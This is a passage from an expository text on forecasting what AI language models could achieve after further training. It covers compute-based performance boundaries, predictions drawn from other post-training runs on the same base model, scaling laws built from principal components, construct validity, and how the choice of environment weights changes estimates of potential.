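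The highest score at each level of compute would have been simpler to use, but it tends to rise with the number of attempts. In the earliest period of the data, 167 models were based on Llama 3 8B and only 15 on Llama 2 13B, so the Llama 3 8B group had many more chances of a lucky result. The highest score can also depend on one unusual model. A model based on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while the next best model from the same base scored 8%. Training on the test questions could produce such a score, but Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

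At 10²⁴ operations, about what an 8-billion-parameter model needs to learn from 20 trillion tokens, the boundaries were as follows.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% |
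| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the boundary as a level a developer can expect to reach with high probability. But by definition, a comparable model picked at random has only a 1 in 50 chance of exceeding it. A skilled team that aims at the benchmark should have better odds, because many models on a public leaderboard are hobby projects or were built for something else. The boundary is a safer guide to what a model probably won't exceed with existing methods. In terms of the earlier formulas, it is somewhere between the average and the best case.

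#### Why compute did better than base-model accuracy

Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts a model's potential after post-training more reliably than the base model's accuracy does. Across families, base models with more compute often scored lower than base models with less, while the boundary for post-trained models rose much more consistently with compute.

A likely reason is that a base model may have learned enough to answer a question but still not answer it in the expected way. Post-training largely fixes this problem, and scores improve most on the benchmarks where the problem would matter most. Base models were far below the boundary for post-trained models on IFEval and MATH Level 5, but already close to it on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge.

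The boundary is smooth partly because it is a high percentile of dozens of models' scores, which is smoother than the individual scores. A smooth boundary doesn't mean that compute can predict a particular model's score.

Base-model accuracy is a better guide to potential when the models compared are closely related. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different points in one model's pre-training. Checkpoints that could solve more problems at least once in several attempts generally also solved more after reinforcement learning. By contrast, *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) compared different base models and found only a weak correlation between their scores on knowledge benchmarks and their performance on a health benchmark after post-training.

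#### Whether the boundaries lasted

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries could predict later models by dividing the leaderboard's models into four periods, from mid-2022 to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to one period and counted how many models in the next period were above it. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That is a good result, but it means the share above the boundary could be anywhere from zero to 4%, when it should be 2%.

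The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. Using compute therefore improved the predictions, but much of their accuracy came from knowing how well the best recent models had done. The comparison covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so it does not test predictions for models larger than any that came before.

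Mathematics was the clear exception. More of the later models exceeded the boundary than should have, and the same happened to a lesser extent with instruction-following. In a separate analysis by size and date, the estimated boundary for 13-billion-parameter models on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, and on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. These figures show how badly a forecast from early members of a class can fail, but they do not measure how much any one model could have improved, because newer models of that size had better base models as well as better post-training. Zhang and colleagues say that a new kind of recipe or architecture could raise the boundary at the same compute, in which case too many new models would appear above the old curve and it would need refitting.

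### Predicting from other runs on the same base model

Different teams often post-train the same base model, and their results form a much narrower class. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) used such results to study which problems a model learns to solve. The study covered eighteen post-training runs on two models with 1.5 billion parameters each: eight on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-Distill) and ten on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (Qwen-Math). Sixteen were public checkpoints from reinforcement learning, and Duan trained the other two to imitate one of those checkpoints.

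Base models usually made 256 attempts at each of up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems, and post-trained models usually made 64. Duan focused on problems that the base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts, and measured the gain, which is how much the success rate rose after post-training. Qwen-Math often failed to put a final answer in the required box, which training corrected, so Duan excluded problems where this happened in more than a quarter of attempts. That left 156 problems for R1-Distill and 249 for Qwen-Math.

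#### The noise ceiling

If a signal correlates with the gains at only 0.4, either the signal is poor or the gains are mostly chance. To tell these apart, Duan estimated the highest correlation that any signal could be expected to reach, called the *noise ceiling*. The method is to split the runs into two halves, average the gains on each problem within each half, and calculate the correlation r between the two sets of averages. A standard formula then estimates R, the reliability of the average over all the runs:

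R = 2r / (1 + r), and the noise ceiling is √R

R is the share of the variation in average gains that comes from what the runs have in common. A perfect predictor of that common part would correlate with the averages at √R. For example, if r is 0.68, R is 0.81 and the ceiling is 0.9.

Duan found a ceiling of 0.89 for R1-Distill and 0.90 for Qwen-Math using only runs with no shared lineage. Runs by different groups, with different algorithms and data, therefore largely improved on the same problems. The ceiling was also 0.89 for both models on problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions. But these figures are for the average of several runs. In a single run, the common part explained only 28% of the variation in gains for R1-Distill and 36% for Qwen-Math, and random variation between attempts explained another 5% to 7%. Most of the rest was specific to the run, so a forecast for one new run will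 be much less accurate than one for the average of many.

#### Why the two base models differ

Duan also compared the two base models on 152 problems that both of them sometimes solved. The runs on each model still agreed strongly with one another, but the average gains on the two models correlated at only 0.25. Correcting for noise raises this to only about 0.3. Invented gains for four problems show how both results can be true:

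| Problem | R1-Distill, run 1 | R1-Distill, run 2 | Qwen-Math, run 1 | Qwen-Math, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 38 | 42 |
| 2 | 38 | 42 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 41 | 37 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The results of run 1 on R1-Distill predict those of run 2 on the same model quite well, but provide no information about which problems would improve on Qwen-Math.

Reinforcement learning could produce this pattern because it makes successful kinds of attempt more frequent. Suppose a base model usually tries to solve a geometry problem with coordinates and fails, but in 3% of attempts it looks for similar triangles and succeeds. Any team that rewards correct answers on problems like this will reinforce that method, so the model's success rate on this problem will rise in most runs. If another base model also succeeds 3% of the time, but by guessing, training has no good method to reinforce,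 and its success rate will not rise in any run.

Duan's results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The gains were almost unrelated to how closely a problem resembled the public training data. Labels for topic, number of steps, need for a key insight and similar features explained only 2% of what was predictable. So the gains seem to depend much more on how a particular base model approaches a problem than on what kind of problem it is.

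The two base models are also more closely related than their names suggest, because DeepSeek made R1-Distill by fine-tuning Qwen-Math on examples of reasoning. A tester who classed them together as "the same base model" would have predicted the gains badly. Some of the difference in gains may come from the test conditions, since R1-Distill could write up to 31,744 tokens per attempt and Qwen-Math only 3,072.

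#### An existing checkpoint as a predictor

Duan then held out each run in turn and tried to predict its gains. One predictor was the gains of a single checkpoint from another family. By "family" Duan means a group of runs with a shared lineage, so this checkpoint came from the same base model but from a different line of training. The alternatives were signals available before any post-training, such as the base model's success rate, the probability it gave to a correct solution, and the success rate of a larger model. The correlations with the held-out run were:

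| Predictor | R1-Distill | Qwen-Math |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint from another family | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| A larger model's success rate | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Best signal from the base model | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| All the signals together | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The checkpoint did better than the best base-model signal for 17 of the 18 runs. Some of its advantage could be artificial, because Duan calculated both sets of gains by subtracting the same estimate of the base model's success rate. When Duan used separate estimates, the checkpoint's correlation fell to 0.37 for R1-Distill and 0.28 for Qwen-Math, which was still higher than the alternatives. Using more checkpoints helped, but the gains got smaller. When Duan allowed runs from any family, checkpoints from one, two, four and seven other runs gave correlations of 0.54, 0.62, 0.66 and 0.67 on R1-Distill.

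The signals available in advance captured 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in the two models' final success rates, but only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in their gains. A model that is already fairly good at a problem will probably be good at it after training, so even a signal that contains no information about learning can predict the final success rate. A tester who wants to know how much training will help should check a forecasting method against gains as well as final scores.

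The method needs at least one earlier run on the same base model, so the first team to post-train a new model cannot use it. Duan's evidence comes only from small models and competition mathematics.

#### Adjusting for a different reward

Earlier runs may have had a different reward from the one a developer now wants to use. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, predict what reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce from models that have already trained on other rewards. In the standard form of this training, which penalises a model for moving away from the base model, the best possible result satisfies

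log p(y) = log p₀(y) + r(y)/b − c

Here p₀(y) is the base model's probability of giving answer y, p(y) is the probability after training, r(y) is the reward, b is the strength of the penalty, and c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training adds the reward to the log-probability, so if the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, the changes in log-probability combine with the same weights.

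Suppose the base model is equally likely to give answers X and Y. Training for accuracy makes X four times as likely as Y, and training for brevity makes X nine times as likely. For a reward that is half accuracy and half brevity, we can predict without training a third model that X will be √(4 × 9) = 6 times as likely as Y. But real training may not reach the best possible result, and many new rewards are not weighted sums of old ones. Hamidieh and colleagues found that even then, the trained models often differed from one another in only a few main ways, so a combination of existing models can approximate the new one.

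### When every similar system has failed

If all the members of a class score near zero, their scores are of very little use for predicting when a later system will succeed. Suppose five relatives of a model have each failed a task. The mean and standard deviation of their scores are both 0, so the formula used for B would predict a score of 0 with no margin of error. Treating each result as a pass or a fail is more sensible. Five failures are then compatible with a success rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. This limit assumes that the new model is typical of the class, which a larger or better-trained model may not be.

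Scores near zero can also hide progress. If a task has 20 steps that all have to go right, a model that gets each step right half the time will complete the task about once in a million attempts. A model with 70% reliability per step will succeed about once in 1,250 attempts, so in ten attempts both models will almost certainly score zero. A model with 98% reliability will succeed about two times in three. Recording how many steps each model completed would show the earlier improvement, but a record of passes and fails would show only a long series of failures and then a sudden success.

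A recent cybersecurity test had this kind of outcome. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the institute's hardest simulated network, while two later OpenAI models did so in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* lists the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and reports that a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

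The test compares successive models rather than following one model as it learns. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures therefore don't show whether it would have succeeded after a little more post-training or needed far more than anyone would pay for.

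## Estimating potential from related abilities

When every similar system has failed at a task, a tester can still estimate a system's potential from its other abilities. Air forces choose trainee pilots this way, by testing coordination and spatial reasoning in applicants who have never flown. A language model that reads code accurately but can't write a working program may seem more likely to learn to write one than a model that can't do either.

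This inference relies on a correlation, and it is easy to use the wrong one. Models that read well now may also tend to write better programs now, but that is a correlation between two present abilities. Evidence of potential has to come from a correlation between an ability now and another ability after training. These invented scores show how different the two can be:

| Model | Reading now | Spotting errors now | Coding now | Coding after training |
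|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 35 | 12 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 18 | 70 |
| 3 | 60 | 20 | 32 | 50 |
| 4 | 70 | 45 | 38 | 70 |
| 5 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 60 |

Reading correlates at 0.99 with coding now and 0 with coding after training, while spotting errors correlates at −0.19 now and 0.96 after training. A developer who chose model 5, currently the best reader and programmer, would end up with a score of 60, while model 4, the best at spotting errors, would reach 70. The developer could not have predicted this from the present scores alone.

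A researcher can find correlations between present abilities by testing each model once. Finding a correlation over time takes much more work, because the researcher has to train every model in the sample and test it again. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Magic Correlations* with models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, then tested them on 20 benchmarks before and after giving them all the same fine-tuning.

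Even on the same benchmark, scores before fine-tuning only moderately predicted scores afterwards, with an average correlation of 0.49 for the smaller models and 0.59 for the larger ones. Scores on science and common-sense questions were among the more predictable. For the smaller models, the correlation was negative on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to (−0.31), and on MNLI, which tests whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another (−0.34). With only nine mixtures, chance could easily produce correlations of that size. Still, if scores on a test are sometimes poor predictors of later scores on the same test, a tester needs good evidence before using them to predict a different ability.

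### How much a correlation narrows a forecast

A correlation of 0.6 reduces uncertainty less than one might expect. If two quantities have a linear relationship with correlation r, then using one to predict the other leaves

remaining spread = original spread × √(1 − r²)

If the correlation between the two abilities is 0.6, the standard deviation of the prediction error is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8 times the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose that scores after training average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and that a model is one standard deviation above average on the related ability. The best prediction is 56, with a standard deviation of 8, so the model's score will probably fall between 40 and 72. Without any information about the model, the range would have been 30 to 70. The correlation would have to be 0.87 to halve the spread.

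Choosing between two models is easier than predicting a score. If scores on the related and target abilities both follow bell curves, the model that is better at the related ability will also end up better at the target about 70% of the time when the correlation is 0.6, and 86% of the time when it is 0.9.

### Reducing many scores to a few

A tester may have scores on dozens of related tests, many of which overlap. Principal component analysis and factor analysis are two ways to summarise them. Suppose four models have taken four tests:

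| Model | Arithmetic | Algebra | History | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 70 | 66 | 58 | 54 |
| X | 54 | 58 | 66 | 70 |
| Y | 42 | 46 | 30 | 34 |
| Z | 34 | 30 | 46 | 42 |

W and X average 62, while Y and Z average 38. W and Y score 6 points above their own averages in the two mathematical subjects and 6 points below in the other two, and X and Z do the opposite. Two numbers for each model, its average and its mathematical lead, are enough to reconstruct every score in the table to within 2 points.

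Principal component analysis finds such numbers automatically. The first component is the weighted combination of test scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the combination that accounts for the most remaining variance while being uncorrelated with the first. Here, the first component is the plain average, which accounts for 78% of the variance, and the second is the mathematical lead, which accounts for another 20%.

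Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where the scores come from:

score on test i = lᵢ₁f₁ + lᵢ₂f₂ + … + eᵢ

The f's are the model's levels on a few hidden factors. The l's, called *loadings*, measure how strongly each factor influences the test. The last term, eᵢ, is whatever is peculiar to that test, such as an answer format that some models get wrong. If a single factor has loadings of 0.9 on arithmetic and 0.8 on algebra, the two tests should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The factor explains 0.9² = 81% of the variance in arithmetic scores, and the other 19% comes from eᵢ. Principal component analysis has no such error term, so its components can include variance peculiar to individual tests.

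Researchers using either method name the result themselves, choosing a label such as "reasoning" or "general ability" after looking at which tests have large weights. Both methods also describe only how the models differ at the time of the test. If training added 20 points to every model's arithmetic score, the correlations, components and loadings would all stay the same.

### Observational scaling laws

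Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used principal components to predict how well models would do on difficult tasks. Researchers usually fit a scaling law by training one family of models at several sizes, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead used 77 base models from 21 families that other people had already trained. Their method had four steps:

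1. They collected the models' scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and a few other abilities.
2. They reduced these scores to three principal components, which accounted for about 97% of the variance. The first, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80%. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming.
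3. They compared the components with training compute. Within a family, the first component rose in almost a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Some families gained more from the same compute than others.
4. For each difficult task, they fitted a formula that turns the three components into a predicted accuracy:

accuracy ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The S's are a model's components, and the fit determines the β's and α. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. When the sum in brackets is −4, −2, 0 and 2, the predicted accuracy is 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. Steady improvement on ordinary benchmarks can therefore appear as a sudden leap on a difficult task.

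Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicting the results of the 30 trained with more. They chose four tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because the ability seemed to appear abruptly at a certain scale. Predictions from the components were much more accurate than predictions from compute. For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the compute limit to a quarter of that level because too many of the weaker models were already close to perfect. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas predicted the newer models' results well.

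The method also worked for agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task. Ruan and colleagues used the results of weaker models to accurately predict GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks. Programming ability had a large weight in both formulas.

However, these are predictions of present ability. Ruan and colleagues predicted how GPT-4 would do as an agent from its scores on simpler tests at the same stage of its development. Their formula does not predict how much a model's components would change with further training. The relationship between components and compute can be used to predict the components of a larger model in the same family, but that is an inference from similar systems.

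Ruan and colleagues also predicted the benefit of two of what they call post-training techniques, chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its working, and combining five such attempts into one answer. Both techniques elicit abilities the model already has and involve no further learning.

### Whether the main component is an ability or a measure of size

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If a mathematics test correlates as strongly with a history quiz as with other mathematics tests, its scores are poor evidence of a separate mathematical ability. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the main component in work like Ruan and colleagues' is mostly a proxy for model size.

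Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tests from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and reasoning tasks. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the tests. Parameter count explained 47% of the variation in that factor. Ilić and Gignac had previously found a similar factor in a different set of 591 models and called it "artificial general ability". People have no equivalent of a parameter count, so psychologists who use factor analysis don't have to allow for one.

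Kearns therefore proposed a model in which size influences several factors and the factors influence the scores along an S-shaped curve, with a separate error for each test. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, so no single factor dominated. Kearns attributes this to including size, but a version with the same curve and no allowance for size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to be the reason. All three factors still correlated with size.

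To compare how well the methods predict scores, Kearns held out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated every model's abilities from the other 18. He then fitted a formula to the weakest 80% of scores on the held-out task and used it to predict the strongest 20%.

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Factors that allow for size | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

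The factors did better than the principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one task. It is unclear whether switching to factor analysis would improve predictions. Parameter count alone was the worst predictor on all 19 tasks, so scores on related tasks contain a good deal of information that it does not.

Predictions of potential depend on whether the main factor reflects a model's size or an ability that many tasks share. If it mostly reflects size, which post-training doesn't usually change, training that improves a model's mathematics may do nothing for its other scores. If it reflects a shared ability, improving that ability should help with all of those tasks. Telling which is right requires training models on one task and testing them on others.

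### Tests that predict results after training

A base model that can't write a good answer may still be able to recognise one. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* uses this ability as a predictor in place of knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU, which correlated only weakly with later results on HealthBench. HealthBench marks a model's medical advice against a list of criteria. To do well, a model has to select relevant facts, include necessary warnings and avoid harmful suggestions, none of which a multiple-choice test of knowledge requires.

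The replacement score uses pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other:

score = share of pairs in which the model gives the better answer a higher probability than the worse one

To make the pairs, one language model wrote an answer that met every criterion, and another checked it and sent it back for correction until it passed. The first model then wrote a version of about the same length that failed only a chosen number of the criteria. For example, the worse answer to a question about cardiac arrest might wrongly recommend vasopressin as a replacement for epinephrine but otherwise be sound. This produced 28,683 pairs covering medicine, law and finance, complicated instructions, and creative writing. When people checked 100 of them, they agreed with the labels 92% of the time.

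Across 16 base models, the replacement scores correlated above 0.90 with the results of the same models' fully trained versions. These correlations relate earlier scores to later results, so they are the right kind of evidence. On complicated instructions the correlation was 0.91, so the errors in predicting the later results would still be 41% as spread out as the results themselves. But the models ranged from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and a developer usually chooses between more similar candidates. If the candidates' scores were only a quarter as spread out and the relationship were otherwise the same, the correlation would fall to about 0.48.

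The score also seems to measure something besides recognising good answers. Random guessing would score 50%, but Qwen2.5-7B averaged only 41% across the four subjects, even on pairs where the worse answer broke several criteria. One possible explanation is that weak base models often fail to give their choice in the required form. The score could still help predict results after training, but for a different reason from the one the study gives.

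The study also trained three of the models on HealthBench with the same reinforcement learning method. Their final ranking matched the ranking by replacement score. Qwen3-4B overtook the larger Qwen2.5-7B, which a forecast based on size would have got wrong. The match is encouraging, although a random ordering of three models would be right one time in six. The study describes a high score as necessary for success but not sufficient, because a model might recognise good answers and never learn to write them.

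#### Predicting which models will make good coding agents

A coding agent has to read files, run commands and edit a program over many steps, and most base models can't use the tools at all. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) tested six base models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real software. Five of them fixed nothing, but scored between 39% and 81% after post-training. The sixth scored 20% as a base model, but ranked only fourth after all six were post-trained. Yu and colleagues suspect that it did better at first simply because it was more familiar with the format of an agent's work.

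Simpler coding tests avoid the problem with tools, but some of them are poor predictors. Yu and colleagues compared how ten base models ranked on these tests with how their post-trained versions ranked on SWE-bench Verified. The rank correlation was −0.39 for HumanEval and 0.09 for MBPP, both of which ask for short, self-contained programs. It was 0.83 for RepoBench, which asks a model to complete code that depends on other files. One reason for the poor results may be that the MBPP scores were too close together, ranging only from 67% to 86%, while the later SWE-bench Verified scores ranged from 39% to 81%.

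Yu and colleagues' solution was to let the base model join near the end of someone else's work. They took successful repairs by stronger models and ran the software's tests after each change to find the first one that fixed the fault. They then gave the base model everything up to that point and measured three things:

- the probability it assigned to the successful change;
- how often it picked that change out from three that had failed;
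- how often it fixed the fault in at least one of 32 attempts.

With repairs from a different benchmark, DeepSWE, the three measures had rank correlations of 0.96, 0.87 and 0.95 with later SWE-bench Verified results. All three are higher than RepoBench's 0.83, but with ten models an observed correlation of 0.83 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.96. The developers had also post-trained their models in different ways, so Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models identical fine-tuning. All three measures ranked these models correctly when the repairs came from a benchmark called SWE-Pro, but some agreed less well when the repairs came from other sources.

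This method needs a recorded success from a stronger system. A developer trying to catch up with the best existing agents can get one, but a laboratory cannot use the method to find out whether its model could become the first to do something dangerous, because no system has done it yet.

### Why correlations in people may not hold in machines

Psychologists can infer a lot from a few tests because they know how abilities correlate in people. For instance, someone who is good at continuing number sequences is likely to be good at many other kinds of reasoning. Sanghi and Dowe's short program for taking IQ tests shows that this inference can fail badly for a machine.

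*IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes how the program worked. It was a quarter of a semester's work for a third-year undergraduate. To continue a sequence such as 7, 10, 13, 16, it checked for a constant difference, a constant ratio, squares, Fibonacci numbers and a few other patterns. For questions that asked for the beginning or end of a word, it had a list of 25,143 words. It could not attempt the other kinds of question, so Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score for guessing on those.

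A person who can continue these sequences has probably also learned to read, follow an argument and plan a journey, but the program's success was no evidence that it could do any of those things. The opposite mistake is also possible. Reading distorted letters takes people almost no thought and probably has little to do with their general intelligence, but at the time it was so hard for computers that websites used it to block automated visitors.

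Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that correlations and factor loadings depend on the population they come from, and that machines have no natural population. Anyone can write a program that fails the easy questions and answers the hard ones. A researcher could also change every correlation in a sample of machines by adding a thousand copies of one program.

Language models have much more in common with each other than arbitrary programs do, so correlations among them are more likely to hold for the next model, though they can still change. Among the smaller models that Fan and colleagues trained, a data mixture that improved the score on one benchmark often lowered the scores on others of the same kind. Among the larger models, related benchmark scores tended to improve together, so a tester who had studied only the smaller models could have gotten even the direction of the relationship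 wrong.

Defining the similarity of tasks mathematically is one way to avoid depending on a population. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *The Arrangement of Abilities*, proposes treating two tasks as close if a short program can turn an acceptable solution to one into an acceptable solution to the other. Sorting a list from smallest to largest is close to sorting it from largest to smallest, because one extra instruction reverses the result. No procedure can find the shortest such program in every case, for reasons related to the halting problem. Even if the necessary change is short, a particular system may be unable to learn it in the time available.

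### Inferring abilities from one system's own results

A tester can also estimate the abilities of a single system by varying what the tasks require. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) does this with a *measurement layout*, a diagram of how a task's features and a system's abilities combine to produce success or failure, with a formula for each connection.

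Suppose an agent has to find a reward in a simulated room. If it fails when the reward is small and far away, the cause could be poor vision or poor navigation. If it then reaches large rewards at any distance but misses small ones even nearby, the problem is probably vision. Burden and colleagues do this for many tasks at once. In simplified form, their formula is

chance of success ≈ σ(navigation − distance) × σ(vision − smallness)

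Each σ converts the margin between an ability and the task's demand into a number between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies the two numbers because the agent needs both abilities, since good navigation doesn't help an agent that can't see the reward. The full version also allows for rewards behind the agent, a preference for turning left or right, and random error. A program tries many possible levels of each ability and finds the ones that best explain the agent's successes and failures.

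Burden and colleagues applied the layout to 68 agents entered in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition, using their results on 69 tasks. The agents' success rates ranged from 4% to 99%. The best agents were good at both navigation and vision, the worst were good at neither, and some in the middle were noticeably better at one than the other. Each estimate comes from an agent's own results, so it does not change when other agents join the competition, but it does depend on the layout being right. For example, if an agent misses distant rewards because it forgets where they were, a layout that leaves out memory may lead to an underestimate of its navigation ability.

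A layout describes present ability, but it can also show which improvement would help most. Suppose the navigation part of the formula is 0.9 for some task and the vision part is 0.2, so the agent succeeds 18% of the time. Perfect navigation would raise its success rate only to 20%, while increasing the vision part to 0.8 would raise it to 72%. The tester can't tell from one set of test results whether the agent could learn to see that well. They would need to estimate the same abilities again at later checkpoints, or train a copy of the agent and check whether its vision improves.

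## How the choice of environments changes the estimate

A tester who trains a copy of a system to see what it learns has to choose an environment, and a different choice may give a different answer. In the invented table for systems A and B, A averaged 45 after 100 units of training and B averaged 63.3, on the assumption that the three environments were equally likely. Suppose instead that environment 1 has a probability of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, perhaps because most customers train their copies on the same kind of legal documents. The averages become

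A: 0.8 × 55 + 0.1 × 45 + 0.1 × 35 = 52

B: 0.8 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 90 = 47

A now has more potential than B, although neither system has changed. If environments 2 and 3 remain equally likely, A has the higher average whenever the probability of environment 1 is above 0.7. A tester who is sure that this probability is between 0.75 and 0.9 can therefore rank the two systems without knowing its exact value.

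The chance of reaching a threshold also depends on the weights. B reaches 60 only in environments 2 and 3, so its chance falls from 2/3 to 0.2.

### Average, best and worst cases

The worst case is the best-case formula with the lowest expected score in place of the highest:

Worst(s, P, t) = the lowest E[S(s, e, t)] over all environments e in P

| Potential at 100 units | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 45 | 63.3 |
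| Average with weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 52 | 47 |
| Best case | 55 | 90 |
| Worst case | 35 | 40 |

A company that licenses thousands of copies, which customers will train in whatever way suits them, should look at the average, because it wants to know how good the copies will be on the whole. Someone who controls the training should look at the best case. A buyer who has no say in the training, and doesn't know how likely each environment is, may prefer the worst case, which is the level the buyer can expect even in the least helpful environment. (When people fear an ability, the highest score is the one that worries them, so the "worst case" in a safety decision usually means the best case here.)

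With the weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, B has a better best case and a better worst case than A, but a lower average. Someone who compared only the extremes would choose B, even though A would score 15 points higher in 80% of cases.

The best and worst cases ignore probabilities, so one very unlikely environment can change them completely. Suppose we add an environment in which a faulty program marks every right answer as wrong, and both systems end up scoring 0. Their worst cases are now equal, so the worst case can no longer help us choose between them. But if the faulty environment has a probability of one in a thousand, each average falls by less than a tenth of a point. Worst-case estimates are therefore useful only if someone has thought carefully about which environments to leave out.

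### Giving every environment the same weight

Equal weights depend on how somebody has divided up the environments, so they aren't a neutral choice. If a tester splits environment 1 into two versions that differ only slightly, the two together get half of the total weight instead of a third. A's average then rises to 47.5 and B's falls to 57.5.

If we include every possible environment to avoid this, the no-free-lunch theorems may apply, and all learners would have the same average. In the version that David Wolpert proved in 1996, a learner sees some labelled examples and has to label others. The theorem assumes that every possible assignment of labels is equally likely and that only unseen examples count towards the score. If there are two labels, every learner then averages 50%.

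Suppose a learner has seen ten photographs, each labelled "cat" or "dog", and must label an eleventh. For every possible set of labels in which the eleventh is "cat", another has the same first ten labels but "dog" for the eleventh. Under the theorem's assumption, these two are equally likely, so any answer is right half the time and the first ten labels don't help.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a similar result for agents that act and receive rewards. The environments are finite-state machines. Hibbard assumed that all machines with the same number of states have equal weight and no machine ever returns to an earlier state. Every agent then scores exactly the average of the possible rewards, which is 0.5 if the rewards are 0 and 1.

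The proof pairs each machine that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state with an otherwise identical machine that gives 0 there. An agent behaves the same way in both until it reaches that state, and because the state never recurs, the agent finds out which machine it is in too late to use the information.

In such a collection of environments, the past contains no information about the future. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that real environments are different. It uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. Almost all random strings have high complexity. Fewer than one in a million can be produced by a program at least 21 bits shorter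 than the string itself.

If real data came from the uniform distribution, it would be as hard to compress as random data. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in collections of real images and tables, and most of the labels took up far less space than random ones would. They also rearranged tables of data about airline delays and clicks on advertisements into images, and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still learned to predict the labels, although the images had no meaningful spatial structure. Patterns that suit one kind of learner therefore seem to be common across very different subjects.

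This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the no-free-lunch theorems that all systems have equal potential, but it does not determine how to weight the environments. All three environments in the table could be full of learnable patterns, whether their probabilities are equal or 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

### Giving simple environments more weight

If real environments tend to have short descriptions, one option is to give environments with short descriptions more weight. Legg and Hutter (2007) did this in *Universal Intelligence*, which defines the intelligence of any agent as a weighted sum of its results in all computable environments. At each step, the agent acts and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. Guessing one head every time is best if the coins are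 fair, but an agent that keeps count can do better if they are biased. The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ over all μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit in that length halves the environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total weight infinite.

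The weights play the same role as D in the working formula for potential. Unlike S, V includes the rewards an agent earns while it is still learning, so an agent that learns quickly can score higher than one that eventually performs better.

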